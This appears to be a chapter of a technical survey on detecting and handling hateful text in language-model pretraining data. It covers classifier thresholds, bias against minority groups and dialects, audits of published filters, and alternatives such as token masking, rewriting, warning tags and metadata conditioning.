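Small changes in a filter's threshold can greatly change how many documents it removes. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered C4 with Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%. Even the 0.2 threshold removed about seven times as many pages as Mendu and colleagues later labelled toxic in C4.

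Developers can't copy a threshold from one detector to another. Mendu and colleagues found that 0.4 worked best for Perspective on web pages, but 0.05 for HateBERT. Developers have to test candidate thresholds on labelled documents from their own corpus, ideally for each language separately.

The choice also depends on how bad each mistake is. If the score is the true probability that a document is hateful, a developer should remove the document when the score exceeds

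*c*_f / (*c*_f + *c*_m)

where *c*_f is the cost of removing a harmless document and *c*_m the cost of keeping a hateful one. If keeping a hateful document is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2. If removing a harmless one is four times as bad, it is 0.8.

Raw scores are rarely true probabilities, however. Developers often train classifiers on sets with a much higher share of harmful text than the web has. To raise recall, Maini and colleagues also counted errors on unsafe examples 100 times as much when training their larger classifiers. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of hateful and harmless documents gives a page a score of 0.80, which means odds of 4 to 1 that the page is hateful if both kinds are equally common. In the invented corpus, harmless documents outnumber hateful ones by 199 to 1, so the odds are 4 to 199, or a probability of about 2%.

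It also helps to look at the additional documents that a change to the filter would remove, rather than at overall precision. If lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 removes 1,000 more hateful documents and 30,000 more harmless ones, only about 3% of the newly removed documents are hateful, even if the filter's overall precision is still about 43%.

A quota avoids these calculations but can perform badly when hate is rare. The Apertus rule, which removes the top-scoring 5% of documents in each language, would discard 500,000 from the invented corpus. Only 50,000 documents in that corpus are hateful, so precision couldn't exceed 10% even with a perfect classifier.

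Recall is harder to check than precision because auditors have to sample the unflagged documents, as in the audit described earlier. With the weaker classifier, only about one in 990 unflagged documents is hateful, so auditors would have to read nearly 10,000 to find ten hateful ones.

### Polite superiority claims and coded language

Detectors can miss an essay that calmly argues that one people should govern another, because it contains few of the words that raise a detector's score. The data used to train detectors make this problem worse. The Dolma classifiers were trained on online comments. Maini and colleagues strengthened one of their classifiers with examples that came largely from internet forums and toxic comments, though they also included a machine-generated collection designed to contain subtler hate. A classifier can score well on such data by learning to recognise abusive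 language, but still give low scores to politely worded racism and high scores to angry comments about football that aren't hateful.

The rubric can cause the same error. The one Maini and colleagues used gives prejudiced remarks without aggressive intent a 3 and slurs a 4, so a developer who removes only pages rated 4 or 5 could keep the polite essay. Arnett and colleagues' approach suits superiority claims much better. They rate each of five kinds of harm from 0 to 3, and their highest score covers any text that promotes one group's superiority, whatever its tone. They also told annotators to disregard slurs.

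They later undo some of the benefit by adding up the five scores and classifying a text as "toxic" only if the total is at least 7. An essay with the maximum score for racism and zero for everything else totals 3, which counts as mild toxicity. For superiority claims, a threshold on the single highest score would be safer.

Coded language is also hard to detect. A writer may refer to a minority by a number, a brand name or an innocent-looking phrase that regular readers understand. The meaning can't be inferred from the text alone, so a classifier must already have learned the code. Writers can also replace a code once outsiders recognise it, and the classifier won't learn the new one until somebody labels examples of it.

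Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors disproportionately missed the hateful tweets on which annotators had disagreed. These probably include polite and coded texts. More encouragingly, hatred based on race or religion was usually underrepresented among the missed tweets, while political and gender-based hatred was overrepresented. But a low miss rate for racist insults in tweets is little evidence that detectors would catch racist essays.

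A second-stage judge can't catch hateful text that the first stage passes, so the developer needs other ways to send it such documents. One is to have the judge read a sample of low-scoring essays, sermons and political pages, where claims of superiority are most likely. Another is to ask experts for a current list of coded terms and send the judge every document that matches. A word list is the quickest detector to update, but it is a poor filter, so matches are better judged than removed automatically.

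## Checking whose writing a filter removes

The invented hate filter removes 28,000 harmless documents, or 0.28% of the harmless text in the corpus. The rate could be much higher for harmless text by or about a minority, because such text often shares its vocabulary with the abuse aimed at that minority.

### Why filters mistake harmless text for hate

People who write hate speech name their targets, so in many training sets the names of minorities appear mostly in hateful examples. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences in the HateXplain collection that contain a neutral word for a marginalised group. If a classifier based its score only on the presence of such a word, the best score it could give each of these sentences would be 0.85, and the invented filter, which removes everything at 0.80 or above,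 would remove them all.

Researchers tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they often relied on the names of groups to flag text. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it flagged at least 185 harmless sentences. The researchers also swapped the names of groups in otherwise unchanged sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with the word "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than the same sentences with the term for the majority group.

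Dialect can cause the same kind of error. African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar, used by many African Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on popular datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

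Some of this bias comes from the labels. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that annotators of one Twitter dataset labelled 98% of tweets in African American English toxic, against 80% of tweets in standard English. For the narrower label "hate", the figures were 4% and 6%. A developer who trains on the narrower label may therefore avoid part of the problem. Giving annotators more context also helps. When Sap et al. told annotators which dialect a tweet was in, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

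Testimony is hard to filter correctly because people who describe abuse often have to repeat the abusive words. A memoir of growing up in a persecuted minority may contain the same insults as a racist leaflet. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. One of them, a small version of Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model that checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs, flagged about 65% of the sentences that quoted or mentioned hate speech to oppose it, and 52% of those with reclaimed slurs.

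### Seven filters on the same web pages

For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe harm filtering only in general terms. They rebuilt seven published filters and ran them on the same five samples of English Common Crawl pages, each containing about 103,000 documents.

To find out whom the filters affected, the researchers counted mentions of named people. Software matched each name to Wikidata, a public database with details such as gender, birthplace and ethnic group. The researchers then grouped the people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial group includes African Americans and some other minorities in Western countries. The table shows the average number of mentions per sample and the share that each filter removed.

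| | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
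| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All five harm filters removed mentions of women, Western and post-colonial combined, at a higher rate than mentions of men, but the effect on the corpus is small. Even C4's word list, which removed the most, would lower women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. For Perspective, the gap between Western women and Western men is about four mentions per sample.

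Not all of these removals are mistakes. The most common matches for C4's list were sexual terms, and the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed most often were pornographic actors. The table therefore gives removal rates, which include correct removals, rather than false-positive rates.

HateBase was the only harm filter that removed mentions of post-colonial women at a higher rate than mentions of any other group. Its five most common matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so it would flag a history of slavery and many ordinary biographies.

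The classifiers often disagreed about which sentences were harmful. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, of which profanity-check also flagged 90% and Dolma's classifier 77%. Profanity-check and Dolma's classifier each flagged over 2,000 sentences, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer who replaced one of these two with the other would remove a similar amount of text, but mostly different sentences.

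Quality filters cannot replace harm filters. The researchers trained one quality filter to favor text that resembles Wikipedia and another to favor text that resembles OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those a harm filter had flagged (93.5% elsewhere in the paper). The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both would therefore increase the share of harmful sentences in the corpus.

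The benchmark covers only people with a Wikidata entry, and Western men are heavily overrepresented among them. It can't show how the filters treat a dialect, or a community whose members rarely appear in Wikidata.

### Four filters and three guardrails

A later audit by Stranisci and colleagues included words for genders and nationalities as well as names. The team ran four pretraining filters on sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl documents, and 72,659 of the sentences were flagged by at least one filter. For comparison, the team took 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents, then ran three guardrails on both sets.

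The systems often disagreed. Kappa between the guardrails MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard was 0.60, but Llama Guard agreed with them less, at 0.34 and 0.30. C4's word list, a plain list of sexual words, agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard better than Llama Guard did, at about 0.50 with each. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. MD-Judge found 2,948 sentences with toxic content or harmful portrayals of people that all four filters had missed.

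The next table shows how often six of the seven systems flagged sentences that mention particular groups.

| Sentences that mention | C4's word list | HateBase | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
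| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The seventh system, HateBERT, flagged under 1% of the sentences for every group, possibly because the team used its default threshold, which is too high for web pages.

C4's list and the three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. HateBase flagged them less often, because its slurs mostly target other groups.

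These percentages are high because they cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't mean that C4's list removes half of all sentences about men. A group could have a high rate in this table and still lose few sentences overall if the filters rarely flagged sentences about it. Nearly all of the flagged sentences about Central America matched a list of sexual words and almost none matched HateBase, so a cluster of sexual adverts might explain the region's figures.

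The two students who judged 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. These percentages aren't false-positive rates for hate, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students decided whether to remove each sentence, not whether it was hateful. They would have kept an advert for call girls, for example, because removing it might make sex workers less visible. Still, they cited first-person testimony 16 times as a reason to keep a sentence, and hate speech or discrimination 14 times as a reason to remove one.

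### African American English in pretraining corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a dialect classifier to search 12 open corpora for African American English. The classifier found the dialect in at most 0.18% of the documents in any corpus, and in only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a strict selection of educational pages.

C4 is available with and without its word-list filter. The classifier labels 447,032 of the unfiltered version's 395 million documents as African American English, and 280,604 of the filtered version's 365 million. The list removed about 37% of the documents labeled African American English but under 8% of all documents.

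The dialect counts include many mistakes. Three native speakers read a sample of the C4 texts and found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts the classifier was most confident about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters on web text. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Only one of the 16 measured toxicity, and most of the others measured quality. If a developer corrects only the hate filter, a quality filter may still remove the same pages.

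The text that remains can also misrepresent the people who speak the dialect. In the filtered version of C4, annotators judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Some of these texts came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but their agreement on which ones was no better than chance (a kappa of −0.02), so that figure is weak evidence.

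### Measuring false positives by group

None of these studies measured how often a filter removes harmless web documents from each group. A developer can measure this by having people label a sample of documents from each group and then calculating each group's false-positive rate.

Removal rates alone can mislead, because a filter should remove more documents from a topic that attracts more hate. The developer also needs separate figures for text about a group, text by its members and text in its dialect. Text about a religion, for example, may include writing by hostile outsiders and leave out what believers write on other subjects, such as gardening. Authors' identities are rarely known, so pages from community newspapers or organisations may be the best available sample of members' writing.

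Suppose 200,000 documents in the invented corpus are about a minority religion, and 2,000 of them (1%) are hateful. A false-positive rate of 3% would remove 5,940 of the 198,000 harmless ones, and a rate of 1% would remove 1,980. At 3%, documents about this religion make up 2% of the corpus but 21% of the filter's 28,000 mistaken removals. The false-positive rate is 0.23% for the rest of the corpus and still 0.28% overall.

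The 3% of harmless text that the filter removes could be concentrated in a few kinds of document. If 12,000 of the harmless documents are accounts of persecution, and the filter mistakenly removes 4,500 of them, the corpus loses 37.5% of those accounts but under 1% of the other harmless text about the religion.

#### How much to read

If a filter wrongly flags 3% of one group's harmless documents and 1% of another's, auditors who check 200 random harmless documents from each group can expect to find 6 and 2 wrong flags. The 95% Wilson intervals would be 1.4–6.4% and 0.3–3.6%, which overlap. Auditors would need about 770 harmless documents per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Larger differences require smaller samples. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that about 200 cases per group are enough to detect that one group has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%.

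Auditors can save work by sampling the removed documents instead. If the filter catches 84% of the hateful documents about the religion, as it does in the whole corpus, it removes 1,680 of them along with the 5,940 harmless ones. In a sample of 200 from these 7,620 removals, about 156 should be harmless. Scaling that up to all the removals gives a false-positive rate of 3.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. The auditors can divide by all 200,000 documents without an exact count of the harmless ones, because nearly all of them are harmless.

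This shortcut doesn't measure how many hateful documents the filter missed, which the test also needs. In Sabadin and colleagues' experiments, a word list flagged 52.7% of the harmless look-alikes in English but only 4.3% of those in Arabic. The list covered so little Arabic that it also missed every sentence of implicit hate in that language, so the lower rate doesn't show that it treated Arabic speakers better.

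Chance can also make a filter's error rate look higher for one group than for others. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if ten groups have 100 test cases each and the same true error rate of 10%, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates will average 9.2 percentage points. They recommend shuffling the results among the groups many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

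### Remedies and the hate they readmit

A developer who finds a high false-positive rate for one group can raise the threshold for documents about that group, have a more capable judge check the removals, or ask people to restore harmless text. Each option may also readmit hateful text. The table uses invented accuracies to show how each option would affect the 5,940 harmless and 1,680 hateful documents that the filter removed.

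| Remedy | Assumed effect | Harmless documents restored | Hateful documents readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold for this group | False-positive rate falls to 1%, recall to 60% | 3,960 | 480 |
| Good context-aware judge | Clears 80% of harmless and 5% of hateful removals | 4,752 | 84 |
| Poor context-aware judge | Clears 40% of harmless and 5% of hateful removals | 2,376 | 84 |
| Human review | Restores 90% of harmless and 3% of hateful removals | 5,346 | 50 |

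A higher threshold takes the least work but restores the fewest harmless documents for each hateful one, about eight. It is worthwhile only if keeping a hateful document is less than about eight times as bad as losing a harmless one. The hateful documents it restores are also about the group that the change was meant to help, which is Sabadin and colleagues' main objection to making a filter less sensitive. The developer also needs software to identify which documents qualify for the higher threshold, and the errors that Deas and colleagues found suggest that this software may be unreliable for dialects.

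A context-aware judge does better, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the filter, but the choice of judge matters. In Sabadin and colleagues' English tests, the guardrail model PolyGuard missed only 0.7% of implicit hate but flagged 60.7% of the harmless look-alikes, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% and flagged 26.2%. The look-alikes were deliberately difficult, and neither model was built to filter hate speech. Both of these larger models separated hateful from harmless sentences much better than the small Qwen3Guard in nine of the eleven languages, but hardly better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin script. So a developer can't assume that a judge that works in English will work in other languages.

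Human review is feasible for one group. At three minutes each, one person could read all 7,620 removed documents in about 380 hours, or nine to ten working weeks. For dozens of groups, the developer would need a shortcut. Hartmann and colleagues describe one that is common in online moderation, where people check only texts that score near the threshold. Reviewers would then see the court report, which scored 0.83, but not a memoir that scored 0.97. The developer could also read a sample of the removed pages from each source and restore all of them if nearly all the sampled pages are harmless, as they might be for a museum's archive. A community newspaper might qualify too, but restoring it could also bring back hateful text from its comment section.

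Retraining the classifier may avoid much of the trade-off. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to detect toxic text while penalizing it for relying on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false positives for African American English, with little effect on hate speech detection. A developer would need to repeat the test on web documents and for the other groups the filter affects.

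## Removing, rewriting, labelling or down-weighting flagged text

In the hypothetical example so far, the hate filter has removed every document it flagged. A developer could instead remove only the flagged words, rewrite them, label them, or give the document less weight in training. The choice matters most for the 28,000 flagged documents that aren't hateful.

Suppose one of these is a 2,000-token history essay about a supremacist pamphlet. It quotes 240 tokens of the pamphlet, including a claim that one race was born to rule another. The historian explains who paid for the pamphlet, how it spread and why its statistics were false. The essay is a "mention" under the decision tree, but the quotations push its score over the filter's threshold.

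### Document weights in the training loss

Several of these options amount to changing a weight in the training loss. Let *L*_d be the sum of the losses on the tokens of document *d*, and *w*_d the document's weight. The loss on a batch of *N* tokens is then

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ_d *w*_d *L*_d

*LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) uses a weighted loss of this kind, with a second model that sets the weights. In ordinary training every weight is 1. The optimiser updates the parameters using the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. A document's weight multiplies its contribution to the gradient. At a weight of 0.25 the essay contributes a quarter as much as usual, and at 0 it contributes nothing, as if the developer had dropped it. *DataFlex* (2026) likewise describes data selection as a special case of reweighting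 in which every weight is 0 or 1.

Giving a document zero weight has exactly the same effect as removing it only if the model can't use it as context when predicting other text. A training sequence often holds several documents, so a zero-weight document could still serve as context for the next one. Removing the document also frees its place in the batch, whereas the model still has to process a zero-weight document.

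#### Lower loss weight or lower sampling weight

A developer can down-weight flagged text by multiplying its loss by 0.25 or by sampling it a quarter as often. Over one pass through the invented corpus, a sampling weight of 0.25 would leave about 17,500 of the 70,000 flagged documents, 10,500 of them hateful. The essay would have a 75% chance of being left out. With a loss weight of 0.25, the model would train on all 70,000, but each would affect it less.

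Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Data Schedule* that changing the loss weight of a text and changing how much of it the model sees can produce different models. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the loss weight of the mathematics, on the same data, raised the score on a school mathematics test from 27.7% to 38.6% and the score on a general knowledge test from 31.4% to 32.3%. The models that saw more mathematics at the ordinary weight did not match this pair of scores. The experiment raised the weight of useful text rather than lowering the weight of hateful text, so it doesn't show which method suits a hate filter. The effect of a loss weight also depends on the optimiser. In the simplest kind of training, halving a document's weight is the same as halving the learning rate for that document, but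 this isn't exactly true of AdamW, which rescales its updates.

Automatic weighting schemes can interfere with weights that a developer has set for safety. *DataFlex* describes a scheme that gives more weight to text with higher loss. If hateful pages are unusual and hard to predict, such a scheme would raise their weights again, so the developer should apply the safety weights last.

Down-weighting limits the damage when a classifier flags harmless documents, because they stay in the training data. But the 42,000 hateful documents that the filter caught would still have as much influence as 10,500 at full weight, and the historian's rebuttal would lose as much influence as the pamphlet's claims.

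### Removing or masking only the flagged tokens

Developers already edit documents in this way to remove personal information, as *Beam Model Technical Report* describes. For hateful text, a developer can put the weights on tokens instead of documents:

*L*_d = −Σ_i *m*_i ln *p*(*x*_i | *x*_1, …, *x*_{i−1})

Here *x*_i is the document's *i*th token, and *m*_i is 0 if the token is flagged and 1 otherwise. With this method, called loss masking, the model still reads the pamphlet's words when it predicts the historian's next sentence, but it doesn't learn to produce them. Token removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model can't read it either.

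#### The medical experiment

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared both methods with dropping whole documents. They wanted models that knew as little as possible about medicine but still knew biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

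To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Language models described each feature in words and picked out the 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it four standard deviations more strongly than average. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so it could cover all of "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

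Running the autoencoder on a whole corpus would take too much computation, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. This classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. It reached an F1 of 0.89 against the autoencoder's labels on web pages. Training it on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well, which would help a developer who has only document labels for hate.

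The effect of filtering can be expressed as a compute slowdown, by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, the estimate was less than 1/7,000 of the compute used to train the filtered model with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. At the same level of medical ability, token filtering also reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

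Loss masking directly stops the model from learning to predict the masked tokens, which gives it some advantage when methods are compared by prediction loss. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave the largest models multiple-choice exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but lost almost nothing in other subjects, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering.

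#### Why hate may be different

Medicine has a large vocabulary of its own, so removing medical tokens leaves a gap in the training data. A hateful sentence, however, can consist entirely of ordinary words, such as "born", "rule" and "race", which also appear in thousands of harmless documents. Rathi and Radford found that, after token removal, their model learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered one, probably because it could distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. They note that this would not work for toxicity, since a model will have seen the same tokens in other contexts.

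The labels would probably be worse too. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Their medical classifier had an F1 of 0.89, while HarmFormer had an F1 of 0.51 on pages that promote hate or violence. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests a hate filter would start with far more errors. A topic feature might also respond equally to the pamphlet and the historian's discussion of it.

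Filtering hateful text also has a different aim from filtering dangerous knowledge. A developer may want a model that can't give detailed instructions for a dangerous procedure, but a model that can't recognise a supremacist argument would be poor at moderating or rebutting one. Rathi and Radford hypothesise that their results will extend to traits such as a model's character.

#### Masking toxic text

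Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested loss masking on toxic text. They took OLMo 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from just before the end of its pretraining and repeated the last 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5% of the data with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. These documents contained 212 million tokens, 97 million of them in sentences that the classifier rated non-toxic, so dropping whole documents would have discarded a good deal of harmless text.

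One model was trained on all the Reddit text in the ordinary way. A second was trained with the loss masked on sentences that were definitely or possibly toxic. A third used an "unlikelihood" loss on definitely toxic tokens, −ln(1 − *p*), which penalises the model for giving them a high probability. The second and third models produced less toxic text than the first, and their internal representations were better for telling toxic comments from harmless ones. A model trained only on the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve at telling them apart.

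Masking looks safer than the unlikelihood loss, which made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. The unlikelihood loss also does more damage when the classifier is wrong, because it trains the model not to predict harmless words. With masking, toxic output still rose slightly as the team added more toxic data. The experiment is more relevant to hateful content than the medical experiment, but it covers only the end of one small model's pretraining, and its labels came from the kind of word-fragment classifier that confuses quotation with endorsement.

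In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained models on facts about invented authors while masking the authors' names. These models gave a name in 4% of their answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training, but they also gave fewer fully correct answers (21% compared with 28%). A model could similarly learn most of the essay's information about the pamphlet without learning to recite the pamphlet itself.

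### Rewriting the toxic passages

Rewriting keeps the document readable, which removal may not. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, propose a method for rewriting toxic text before training. It has three parts:

1. A prompt asks a language model to rewrite the text without toxicity and keep its meaning.
2. A second, smaller model, trained on toxic text, predicts each next token alongside the first. The software lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most in comparison. The more the two models' predictions differ, the more tokens it suppresses and the more strongly.
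3. The software generates several rewrites and picks the one with the highest value of λ(1 − *t*) + (1 − λ)*s*, where *t* is a toxicity score, *s* is similarity to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. In the main experiments λ was 0.5.

The team rewrote a collection of short hateful statements, fine-tuned existing models on the result and had each model continue each test prompt 25 times. For the older model GPT2-XL, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic (toxicity probability) fell from 0.54 to 0.18. The paper's abstract gives a fall from 0.42, but that is the score of the best competing methods. The average toxicity score of the most toxic continuation fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Three larger models started between 0.59 and 0.79 and ended at 0.16 or below.

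Shao and colleagues measure meaning by turning the original and the rewrite into vectors and calculating their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They tested the parts of the method on GPT2-XL:

| Rewriting method | Toxicity probability | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Prompt and choice of best rewrite | 0.48 | 0.87 |
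| Prompt and token suppression | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| All three parts | 0.28 | 0.87 |

Almost all of the reduction in toxicity came from suppressing tokens. The settings that gave a similarity of 0.87 gave a toxicity probability of 0.28, and the lower probability of 0.18 came from different settings.

The fine-tuned models also produced worse text. GPT2-XL's output became less fluent, and its proportion of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in pretraining, where documents are longer and mostly harmless.

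A high similarity score between a hateful text and its rewrite is also ambiguous. If a pamphlet claims that one people should rule another, a rewrite that keeps the meaning keeps that claim. It may only remove the slurs, leaving a polite version that hate classifiers are more likely to miss. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) acknowledges that some toxic texts can't become non-toxic without losing their meaning. Its rewriting model refused to rewrite some texts, and the researchers dropped them.

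*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compared rewriting toxic or hateful sentences with deleting them, using small models and a 100-million-word pretraining corpus. About 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. When a large language model rewrote them, the trained model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell only a little, and its language ability improved slightly. Deleting them reduced the preference much more but slightly lowered the model's language ability. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own style and biases into the corpus. The rewritten sentences may also have still contained the prejudice in politer words.

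Rewriting also creates a false quotation in the history essay if the software softens the pamphlet's words but leaves the quotation marks. The historian is then rebutting something that isn't in the pamphlet.

### Adding context, refusals and warning tags

Maini and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite harmful pages as educational text that explains the harm, rather than staying as close as possible to the original wording. They built over 100 billion tokens of new text with this and similar methods.

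One of their examples resembles the history essay. The original page is a short caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent explains lynching and racism to a child. The excerpt printed in the paper makes the moral context much clearer but omits the city, the year and the souvenir trade, which a historian would consider the point of the page.

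The team turned pages with safety scores of 1 to 3 into educational text, and pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a polite refusal with a reason. It then rewrote those conversations as articles with a moral lesson, because people also learn ethics from ordinary reading.

The last intervention leaves the harmful text in place and adds a tag that marks it as potentially unsafe. The team inserted the tag at random points, in an amount equal to 5% of the text's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. When the trained model generates text, the software can check how likely the tag is to come next after each possible continuation and discard the half of the continuations where the tag is most likely.

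The table shows how often models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests as the team added each intervention. Before the test, every model had safety training and then training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
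| Safe text and educational rewrites | 33.6% |
| The above and refusals | 25.1% |
| The above and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The above and warning tags | about 8% |

In Maini and colleagues' results, moral lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for the rewrites, 8.5 for the refusals and about 12 for the tags. These figures don't support their claim that the lessons brought the largest gain. The team added the interventions in a fixed order, so the figures don't measure what each would achieve alone. The tags had to be in the pretraining data to have their full effect. When the team introduced them only in later training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

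These results are only indirect evidence about hate, because the test measured refusals of requests covering many kinds of harm. A model could refuse to write a supremacist leaflet and still make prejudiced assumptions in an ordinary answer.

### Showing the source beside the text

A label can also describe where a document comes from. In metadata conditioning, the developer puts a line of metadata, such as the website's domain name, before each document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) did this for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. The model read the domain name but wasn't trained to predict it.

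Ending training on plain text matters because users rarely supply a source. A model trained with domain names throughout averaged 50.3% on ten tests when the names were left out, against 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way. Adding a final plain-text stage raised the average to 56.7%. The model with that final stage reached this score after 160 billion tokens, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion.

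Conditioning also gives the developer some control over the finished model. When Gao and colleagues began a prompt with Wikipedia's domain name, the model was several times less likely to produce toxic text than an ordinary model prompted without it. For the history essay, a domain name could help the model associate the pamphlet's words with a history journal that discusses them rather than a forum that promotes them.

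The method seems to work by grouping documents from the same site, rather than by relying on the model to understand the domain name. Random codes worked as well as domain names, provided that each site always had the same code. Results for other kinds of metadata are mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topics did not, while *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topic labels did help if they were detailed enough. None of the three teams tested a simple "hateful" or "not hateful" label, which is very coarse.

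A developer could instead use the decision tree's labels and write "quotes hateful text, author opposes it" above the essay. This adds about ten tokens and removes no text, but a wrong label could teach the model to associate serious history with hate. The model also still learns to write hateful text from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues warn that people with access to a model's parameters could manipulate the labels to bring the behaviour back.

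### The history essay under each option

The table compares what would happen to the essay's 2,000 tokens, assuming that the software finds the 240 quoted tokens correctly.

| Option | Original tokens lost | Knowledge kept | New errors risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the essay | 2,000 | None | The model loses the rebuttal as well as the pamphlet |
| Remove the quoted tokens | 240 | The historian's account | The commentary refers to words that are missing |
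| Mask the quoted tokens | None, but the model doesn't learn to produce 240 | The account, and the quotations as context | The model can't quote the pamphlet accurately |
| Rewrite the quotations | 240 replaced | The account and a softened version of the claims | False quotations; politer racism |
| Rewrite the essay as a lesson | 2,000 replaced | The moral point and some facts | Missing names and dates; invented details |
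| Add warning tags | None, with about 100 tags added | Everything | The tags also mark the historian's own words as unsafe |
| Add the source or a label | None, with about 10 tokens added | Everything | A wrong label; the model can still learn to recite the pamphlet |
| Loss weight of 0.25 | None | Everything, but learned more weakly | The rebuttal weakens along with the quotations |

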